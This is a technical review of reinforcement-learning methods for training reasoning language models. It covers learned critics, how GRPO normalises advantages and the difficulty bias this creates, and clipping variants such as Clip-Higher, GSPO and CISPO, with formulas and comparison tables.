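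In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics are more accurate. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The error varied widely between seeds, but its average was about the same at every size. On problems similar to the training data, the mean squared error was 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

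Both groups also built a new kind of critic, which the table compares with ordinary critics. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, who held the policy fixed and counted only changes they could distinguish from sampling noise. The other rows come from Shan and colleagues, who used each critic to pick the best of several possible next steps.

| Test | Chance | Ordinary critic | New critic |
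|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change within a response | 50% | 51.2% | 53.9% |
| Best of 2 steps | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Best of 4 steps | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Best of 8 steps | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Critics' predictions appear to be more reliable for prompts than for individual steps. Shen, Cheng and colleagues compared predictions made before the first token with the average reward of independent responses, and found that the predictions tracked which prompts were hard for the policy. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average advantages of long failed responses were near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. In this setting, a wrong answer to a hard prompt changes the policy little. The near-zero advantages also weaken the pressure towards long wrong answers, which requires a large gap between prediction and reward.

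### The return of critics in 2026

Shan and colleagues built a new critic, GenAC, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. They argue that ordinary critics are limited because they must produce a number in a single pass through the network, and cite results from complexity theory that some value functions are too hard to compute this way. These results concern the hardest cases, but the lack of improvement with size is consistent with them.

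GenAC splits a response into segments. For each segment, its critic reads the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average reward, then outputs an integer from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a value $\hat{v}$ between 0 and 1. Shan and colleagues train the critic by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (R - \hat{v})^2$. The critic's expected reward is highest when $\hat{v}$ equals the policy's probability of success. Training on the particular policy matters, since the trained 8B critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 when prompted for the same predictions.

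Wang and colleagues kept a fast, single-pass critic but changed what it computes. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, R=0)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the chance of success is 50% and a token is three times as likely in responses that succeed as in those that fail, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance becomes 75%. In Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), the critic produces one number per token, and the program adds these up to obtain the log-odds of success. Wang and colleagues train the critic with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. This loss also improved ordinary PPO, but by less. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training, so the method depends on both adding up the log-odds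 and using cross-entropy.

In S3AC, Shen, Cheng and colleagues keep the ordinary linear head and focus on pretraining the critic. Only 5.0% of the starting policy's responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for a policy after 1,600 steps of training. A critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses may therefore learn to associate length with failure. Pretraining on responses from policies of different strengths gave more accurate predictions early in training and a better final policy, although the two pretraining datasets also differed in size.

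The table gives the average accuracy of the trained policies. Each group of researchers used its own set of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Policy | Without critic | Earlier critic method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2% (GRPO) | 50.4% (VC-PPO) | 51.9% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% (GRPO) | 34.6% (PPO) | 41.6% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% (GRPO) | 37.5% (PPO) | 45.9% |
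| S3AC | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4% (GRPO-X) | not tested | 80.5% |
| S3AC | Intern-S2-397B | 85.1% (GRPO-X) | not tested | 87.3% |

GRPO-X is GRPO with several later improvements, so S3AC was compared with a stronger baseline than the other methods were. For the 35B result, S3AC also used the critic to select prompts of medium difficulty. With uniform selection, it scored 79.0%, still above GRPO-X. The 397B run used uniform selection throughout.

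The earlier critic methods did not have a consistent advantage over GRPO. Shan and colleagues found VC-PPO and GRPO about equal in repeated runs. In two comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the *VAPO* recipe scored 32.0% and 37.6%, below GRPO both times. These results contrast with the large gains in the original reports. The settings differ in many ways, including the size of the policy, so a critic recipe that works well in one setting may not in another.

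It is also unclear how much of TPPO's gain comes from better credit for individual steps. Its critic predicted the direction of change only slightly better than chance, yet the policy gained 7.0 to 8.4 points over PPO. The signs of the advantages improved more. With $\lambda = 1$, they agreed with Monte Carlo estimates 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. An advantage's sign depends on the overall level of the critic's prediction as well as on how the prediction changes within the response, so the critic may have helped mainly as a better baseline.

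GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and S3AC takes 27% to 40% more time per step than GRPO-X. Shen, Cheng and colleagues did not systematically test how much their results vary between training seeds.

A critic has a clearer advantage when the policy writes only one response per prompt, because there is no group to average over. Shen, Cheng and colleagues compared S3AC here with two critic-free methods that use the average reward of the whole batch as a baseline. On the 35B model, the best scores were 80.9% for S3AC, 70.4% for REINFORCE++ and 67.4% for FlashREINFORCE. Both critic-free methods improved and then declined. Responses grew rapidly longer with REINFORCE++ and became shorter with FlashREINFORCE, although both started from the same model and used the same training data. FlashREINFORCE also has a different policy loss, so the baseline does not explain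 the whole difference. On a 1.5B model that already produced long reasoning, FlashREINFORCE scored slightly higher than S3AC, at 30.4% against 29.8%.

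## Normalising advantages within a group or batch

GRPO's advantage is a response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected direction of the update, but dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts more influence than others.

### A group of eight

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. All correct responses then have one advantage, and all wrong responses have another:

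$$\hat{A}_{+} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update that such a group produces. They consider the first update on fresh responses and leave out clipping and the KL penalty. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that makes response $i$ more probable, and let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be its averages over the correct and the wrong responses. The advantages of the correct responses add up to $G\sigma$ and those of the wrong ones to $-G\sigma$, so the update is

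$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i g_i = \sigma\,(g_+ - g_-).$$

Without the division, each advantage is $\sigma$ times its normalised value, so the update is $\sigma^2(g_+ - g_-)$. Both versions move the policy towards correct responses and away from wrong ones, but they weight the groups differently.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without division (σ²) |
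|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A group with one correct answer out of eight gets two-thirds as much weight as an evenly split group if the program divides by $\sigma$, and less than half as much if it doesn't. Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the length of the update, but that length also depends on $g_+ - g_-$, which may vary in length between prompts. When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, $\sigma$ is zero. Programs then either skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator, so that the advantages are zero instead of undefined.

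Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a small bonus in the reward, just as it magnifies a small KL penalty included in the reward. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one earns an extra 0.01 for brevity. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as that of a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. If responses became much shorter in such a run, the bonus would explain why they got shorter rather than longer, and the division would explain much of the size of the change.

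### What the division optimises

In a large group, $k/G$ is close to the prompt's success rate $p$ and $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The first step uses the policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \nabla_\theta\, p$, and that the baseline term averages to zero. The second step uses the chain rule. The division therefore makes training ascend the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, the objective mentioned earlier, instead of the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick credit this result to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025).

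GRPO weights a small improvement in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10% and 10 at 1%. It is also 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%, so very easy prompts gain weight too. Liu and colleagues called this unequal weighting a difficulty bias.

The hardest and easiest prompts don't dominate the update, because their success rate $p$ hardly changes as the policy changes. For a policy with one adjustable number $\theta$ for each prompt and a success rate of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this slope by the weight gives GRPO's update.

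| Success rate p | Slope of p (update without division) | Weight | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 10 | 0.10 |

The update is largest for prompts with a 50% success rate, whether or not the program divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A prompt with a 1% success rate contributes about one-fifth as much as a prompt with a 50% success rate if the program divides by the standard deviation, and about one twenty-fifth as much if it doesn't.

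### Weaker weighting in small groups

The weight of 10 requires a very large group. In a group of $G$, a correct answer has its largest advantage, $\sqrt{G-1}$, when it is the only correct one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* derives the exact objective for groups of any size, and its formula implies that the weight on the hardest prompts levels off at this value. For a group of eight, the weight is 1.9 at a success rate of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.01, so an improvement on the hardest of these prompts counts only 1.4 times as much as one on an evenly split prompt, instead of five times. The groups of 64 used for *DeepSeekMath* allow a weight of up to 7.9.

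Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 responses at a success rate of 0.5, and 69 at a success rate of 0.05, for its average update to reach 95% of the large-group value. At a success rate of $p$, keeping the shortfall to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that value requires roughly $1/\big(8\varepsilon\, p(1-p)\big)$ responses.

They also applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts at each problem. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the share from the extreme problems from 14.3% to 17.0%. These figures depend on the assumption that only $\sigma$ differs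 between problems.

The simulation ran for 150 steps on 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable number. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with division by $\sigma$ and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may come from faster learning, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every step at a given learning rate. Also, unlike in a language model, progress on one prompt couldn't help or harm progress on another.

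### The bias of mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a separate bias, which exists even without the division. Over all groups, the average reward $k/G$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$. But only mixed groups, with at least one right and one wrong answer, have nonzero advantages. Among those,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G} \,\Big|\, 0<k<G\right] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

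At a success rate of 0.05, two-thirds of all groups of eight contain no correct answer. In the mixed groups, the average reward is 0.149, about three times the true success rate. The baseline is therefore too high on hard prompts and, by symmetry, too low on easy ones. The error is zero at $p = 0.5$ and grows towards either extreme. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the average in every mixed group is too high, because one correct answer gives an average of $1/G$. Larger groups reduce the error. At a success rate of 0.05, it averages 0.10 for 8 responses, 0.04 for 16 and 0.002 for 64.

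For this prompt and groups of eight, a correct answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.83 before any division. Subtracting $p$ itself instead of the group's mean reward would give 0.95. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much.

The advantages alone don't support that conclusion. On hard prompts, mixed groups have too high a baseline, but they also contain a larger share of correct answers than the policy usually writes. Without the division, the average update over all groups, including the groups that contribute nothing, is exactly $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla_\theta\, p$ at every level of difficulty. The bias in the advantages therefore doesn't shift the undivided update towards or away from hard prompts.

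Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, because the program computes $\sigma$ from the same mixed group. At a success rate of 0.05, the normalised advantage of a correct answer would be 4.36 if the program used the true $p$. In mixed groups of eight, it averages 2.35 and cannot exceed 2.65. Yang and colleagues prove that the normalised advantage of correct answers is too small at every success rate below 0.5, and too large only when $p$ is far enough above 0.5. By symmetry, the penalty for wrong answers is too small on easy prompts. In this case the error does affect the average update, which is why small groups apply less of the arcsine weighting than large ones.

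Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. From each of two datasets, they took 50 prompts that the model had solved exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 new responses to each. The new success rate was below one in eight for 24 of the prompts from MATH and 15 of those from DAPO-Math-17k, so the original estimate had been too high for these prompts and accurate or too low for the rest. The check shows that success rates from small groups are often poor estimates of difficulty, but not that they are usually too high for prompts selected this way.

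### Experiments with a corrected weight

To counter the bias, Yang and colleagues multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on past batches. Their method, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate. The factor is

$$\Phi = \lambda \exp\!\left(\pm\left|\frac{k}{G} - C\right|\right).$$

The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts harder than $C$ and for wrong answers to easier prompts, and negative otherwise. They trained three models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, before and after adding HA-DW to three methods. One of these methods, GSPO, uses a single probability ratio for a whole response.

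| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% → 48.7% | 47.1% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% → 52.5% | 50.2% → 51.7% | 50.7% → 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% → 27.1% | 24.9% → 25.8% | 26.5% → 28.1% |

The average also rose on two programming tests in every setting. Over five runs of GRPO with the 4B model, the gains on the mathematics tests ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points, and all were statistically significant. On MATH problems, the improvement came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels.

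HA-DW also made responses longer, although the reward was the same. When Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same budget of 120 million generated tokens, the gain for the 4B model fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points. Longer training responses therefore account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

It is less clear that the gains come from correcting the bias. Doubling the group to 16 responses removes more than half of the error at a success rate of 0.05, but it raised the 4B model's average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%. HA-DW may work mainly as a new difficulty weighting. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, if a response's weight depends only on whether it is correct and on how many others in the group are correct, the average update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$ times a factor that depends on $p$. HA-DW meets this condition for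 a given $C$. If $C$ is near 0.5, HA-DW gives very hard and very easy prompts even more weight than GRPO does.

The constant $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage equally. This should matter little with AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, because AdamW scales its steps by the gradient's recent size. Yet the 4B model's average accuracy was 47.4% with a $\lambda$ of 1 and 48.7% with a $\lambda$ of 1.3, so more than half of the gain over GRPO depended on this constant.

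### Other ways to normalise

Programs can avoid the arcsine weighting by leaving out the division or by using the same divisor for all prompts.

| Method | Baseline | Divisor | What the average update ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group average | Group standard deviation | About 2 arcsin √p |
| Dr. GRPO | Group average | None | p |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | None | p |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch average | Batch standard deviation | p, for large batches |
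| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | Group average, then batch average | Batch standard deviation | p, for large batches |
| DAPO | Group average, without equal-reward groups | Group standard deviation | About 2 arcsin √p |

Dr. GRPO and RLOO have the same target because their advantages differ only by a constant factor. The difficulty bias comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, so RLOO avoids it by omitting that division, not by using a leave-one-out baseline.

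A batch contains many prompts, so its standard deviation hardly depends on any one of them, and dividing by it only rescales the whole update. *REINFORCE++* states that the remaining bias vanishes as the batch grows, and gives 1,024 as an example of a large batch. Dividing by the batch standard deviation also keeps small reward differences small. If one correct answer in a group earns a brevity bonus of 0.01 and the batch standard deviation is 0.5, the bonus adds only 0.02 to that answer's advantage.

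The basic version of REINFORCE++ doesn't compare responses to the same prompt with each other. In a batch with an average reward of 0.5, every answer in an all-wrong group has an advantage of −1, and every answer in an all-correct group has +1. These contributions average out over many groups, but they add noise for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that RLOO's separate baselines can lead to overfitting on simple prompts and batch statistics make training more stable. Since both baselines give the same average gradient, any such benefit would have to come from the noise in the updates.

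The other version first subtracts the group average, which removes the differences in difficulty between prompts, and then normalises over the batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists similar two-step schemes in several recipes, including the one for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. According to the survey, REINFORCE++ computes the batch statistics over tokens, so long responses count for more. If the earlier four responses were the whole batch, subtracting the group average would give +0.5 to the 300 tokens of A and B and −0.5 to the 700 tokens of C and D. The average over tokens would be −0.2 and the standard deviation 0.46, so the final advantages would be +1.53 and −0.65. In a large batch, subtracting the batch average acts as a nearly constant baseline, which has little effect on the average update if every token has the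 same weight in the loss.

DAPO keeps GRPO's division but discards groups with equal rewards and samples others in their place. If each of a group's $G$ responses is correct with probability $p$, the chance that their rewards are all equal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens to 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. Larger groups cannot prevent this entirely, because for 11.2% of the problems, the Llama model's 64 attempts were either all correct or all wrong.

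Replacing groups that have equal rewards with groups from randomly chosen training prompts doesn't change how prompts count relative to each other, since the discarded groups had zero advantages. It only fills the batch with groups that do contribute. A KL penalty in the loss is an exception, because it acts even on groups with equal rewards. The weighting would also change if the program kept sampling answers to the same prompt until it obtained a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 0.05, only a third of groups of eight are mixed, so this would triple the prompt's influence. Bay and Yearick's simulation appears to have used this method, which was the fastest on the hardest prompts but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

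### A defect or a useful weighting

Liu and colleagues treat the difficulty bias as a defect, and Dr. GRPO removes the division. The argument for removing it is that if the aim is high average accuracy, training should maximise that directly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* also finds no reason to prefer another function of $p$. For a single prompt, the choice of function changes only the step size. A policy flexible enough to solve every prompt has the same optimum under all of these objectives. The weighting can still matter for a real model, which has limited training time and may improve on some prompts while getting worse on others.

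One argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it puts prompts of different difficulty on a common scale. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that the normalised advantages then have an average square of 1 at every success rate. Bay and Yearick regard the extra weight on prompts with very high or very low success rates as a drawback that comes with this property. They consider the division a modelling choice that may help with hard prompts, and leave open whether it improves performance on new problems.

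A stronger argument for unequal weights starts from how people use the model. If a user samples $K$ answers and needs only one to be correct, the relevant measure is pass@k with $k = K$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \big(1 - (1-p)^K\big) = K(1-p)^{K-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

For eight answers, the weight is 7.5 at a success rate of 0.01, 3.8 at 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.5. Optimising the measure therefore requires weighting hard prompts heavily, but this doesn't justify GRPO's weighting, which also favours prompts that the policy almost always solves.

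Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a one-sided alternative that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate. For a success rate $p$, its objective is $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and its weight is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls from 3 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. They interpret the added term, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as regularisation, because it is largest at $p = 0.5$ and keeps some probability on answers that are currently wrong, which may preserve alternative approaches that help on new problems. The full objective is still largest at $p = 1$, so the term slows convergence without changing the target.

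Experiments haven't settled the question. Dr. GRPO changes the averaging over tokens as well as the division by the standard deviation, so comparisons with GRPO don't isolate the effect of the difficulty bias. The results for HA-DW suggest that extra weight on hard prompts can help, provided that the rewards are reliable. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some of the hard prompts during training, HA-DW's gain over GRPO in the 4B model's average accuracy shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6, with GRPO at 43.5% and HA-DW at 44.1%.

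## How clipping limits an update

Clipping determines when an update stops raising or lowering a token's probability. It matters more when training moves the probability ratios further from 1.

### Why the ratio leaves 1

When the policy being updated differs from the one that generated the responses, the usual reason is that training makes several updates from each batch. *DAPO* (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and split these 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches, with one update for each. By the last update, the policy had changed 15 times since it generated the responses.

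Asynchronous training adds a further delay, because the machines that generate responses receive new weights only at intervals. If the weights arrive every 32 updates, the responses come from a policy up to 31 updates old.

The ratio can also differ from 1 even when the weights are identical. Most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Small numerical differences give the two programs slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two such programs on a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters. The ratio between their probabilities fluctuated strongly for unlikely tokens, while the absolute differences stayed small. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, states that a mismatch of this kind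 prevented the reward from rising until the developers corrected it.

Many programs therefore recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). Every ratio then starts at 1, but the generating software still samples the responses from a slightly different distribution.

In mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their subnetworks (experts) for each token, an update can also change which experts are activated. Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts activated for a given response changed after a single update in the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. A token's probability may then jump because different parts of the network compute it. Their earlier remedy, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old policy had used and made the current policy use the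 same ones when computing the ratios. GRPO training of this model did not converge properly without Routing Replay.

### The four cases

PPO and GRPO take the smaller of two terms, $\rho_t A_t$ and $\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t$. When the ratio $\rho_t$ is outside the limits $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, the clipped term is constant, so the gradient is zero if that term is the smaller one. There are four cases, depending on the sign of the advantage $A_t$ and on whether the ratio is inside or outside the limits. The table shows them for $\epsilon = 0.2$, with ratios both below the lower limit and above the upper one.

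| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.5 (outside) | 1.5 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 (outside) | 0.5 | 0.8 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 (outside) | −0.5 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 (outside) | −1.5 | −1.2 | Lowers the probability |

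The gradient vanishes only when a token has passed a limit in the direction that its advantage favours. Clip-high stops the increase of a token with a positive advantage, and clip-low stops the decrease of a token with a negative one. If a token has moved the wrong way, its gradient remains, however far the ratio is from 1. In one formula, the gradient for a token is

$$M_t\, \rho_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t > 0 \text{ and } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } A_t < 0 \text{ and } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

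Clipping removes a gradient but does not pull the policy back. If a single large step takes a ratio from 1.1 to 1.6, clipping does not bring it back down. The ratio may even rise further, because all tokens share the same weights and an update on one token changes the probabilities of others. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and its gradient grows with the distance between them.

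Where clipping does not remove the gradient, the probability ratio acts as a weight on it. Zheng and colleagues point out that this weight lies between 0 and $1+\epsilon$ for tokens with a positive advantage, but has no upper limit for tokens with a negative one. For example, a token with a negative advantage that has become five times as probable gets five times the weight it would have if its probability had not changed.

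*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that, when the advantage is positive, a token whose probability has already risen gets a larger weight than one whose probability has fallen, although the second needs the larger increase. The next update then raises the first token's probability further, which increases its weight again. Clip-high ends this cycle for the current batch once the token's ratio passes the upper limit.

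### Unlikely tokens and Clip-Higher

A limit on the ratio restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. *DAPO* gives an example with $\epsilon = 0.2$, in which a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the token can rise to 0.999. With this $\epsilon$, clip-high cannot affect any token whose old probability is above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

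Consistent with this account, the tokens clipped at the upper limit in *DAPO*'s runs had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore introduced Clip-Higher, which sets the upper and lower limits separately. It keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28, mainly to prevent the policy's entropy from collapsing.

The change is small in a single batch, where the token at 0.01 may now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The effect compounds over batches because each one starts again from a ratio of 1. If every batch raised the token exactly to the limit, its probability would pass 0.5 after 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one. The developers left the lower limit alone because they expected a wider one to push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, so that the policy would stop sampling them.

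### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, object to token-level ratios altogether. They argue that a ratio based on one sampled token cannot correct for the difference between two distributions, so it only adds noise, which builds up over long responses and can cause an irreversible collapse. Their method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), gives each response $y_i$ a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

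$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \rho_{i,t}\right).$$

GSPO clips $s_i$ by the same rule as before, so every token in a response has the same weight, and GSPO either keeps them all or drops them all. Averaging also smooths out the jumps that changes in expert routing and numerical differences cause in individual token ratios, so GSPO does not need Routing Replay.

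A ratio averaged over many tokens stays close to 1, so the limits have to be much narrower. Zheng and colleagues set them to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO in the same experiments. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit lets the whole response become about 1.49 times as probable. If one token's probability rises by half and the others stay the same, the response exceeds that limit.

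Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with four updates per batch. GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, and adjusting the limits did not remove this gap. GSPO still learned faster for the same computation, as measured by training reward and by tests of competition mathematics and programming. The researchers conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The result also shows that a high clipping fraction does not by itself mean that data is being wasted.

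The theoretical argument in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) is weaker than its results. A weight based on one sample is noisy, but it is correct on average over many samples, and a training batch contains many. GSPO's own ratio also differs from the standard correction. If a response has become 1.49 times as probable, the correct weight is 1.49, but GSPO uses 1.0004.

With limits this narrow, the weights are almost always close to 1, so GSPO affects training mainly through which responses it drops. An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. Training the same Qwen model on mathematics with GSPO's clipping gave nearly the same reward curve with or without the sequence-level weights.

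*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that clipping discards every token in a response that falls outside the limits, including tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed. A response inside the limits may still contain large changes that cancel in the average. If one token has become three times as probable and another a third as probable, together they leave $s_i$ unchanged. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO often needs cautious limits to remain stable, which can slow learning.

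### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

MiniMax's developers kept token-level ratios but stopped discarding the gradients of clipped tokens. In early experiments, GRPO had failed to produce long reasoning in their model, and they traced the failure to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. The first update on a batch raised their ratios above the limit, so these words contributed nothing to the remaining updates, up to 15 per batch. Clip-Higher helped less in this setting.

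If a model's answers do not grow longer in training, the reward may therefore still favour longer reasoning, with clipping slowing the rise in probability of the words that introduce it.

The developers' alternative, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), limits the weight itself. Its gradient for a token is

$$\min(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

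The program treats the weight as a fixed number and differentiates only the log probability. The table compares the weights with PPO's for $\epsilon = 0.2$, using a cap of 2 for illustration.

| Advantage | Ratio | Weight in PPO | Weight in CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 | 2 |

CISPO keeps the gradient in both cases where PPO removes it, and it also limits the weight of tokens whose probability has risen despite a negative advantage. It sets no lower limit on the weight, so the probability of a token with a negative advantage can keep falling, although the token's weight shrinks as it does. Lambert says the method trades bias for lower variance, because capping the weights makes the gradient slightly wrong but much less noisy. A related method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE, uses sequence-level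 weights. It applies no correction to responses with positive rewards and restricts the ratio to between 0 and 1 for those with negative rewards.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO reached DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. CISPO also used DAPO's length penalty and its method of discarding groups with equal rewards, so the comparison with DAPO is better evidence about clipping than the larger gap to GRPO. MiniMax kept using CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites Khatri and colleagues, who independently compared recent algorithms and found that CISPO reached the highest final performance.

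### Limits on the change in probability

Qi and colleagues consider Clip-Higher and CISPO to be incomplete remedies. In their view, Clip-Higher merely moves a badly chosen limit, and CISPO keeps applying gradients however far the policy has moved. They trace the problem to the ratio itself. PPO descends from trust region methods, which keep the new policy within a region around the old one where the estimated improvement is reliable. Those methods limit a divergence between whole distributions, such as the total variation:

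$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) - \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s_t)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\big[\,|\rho_t - 1|\,\big].$$

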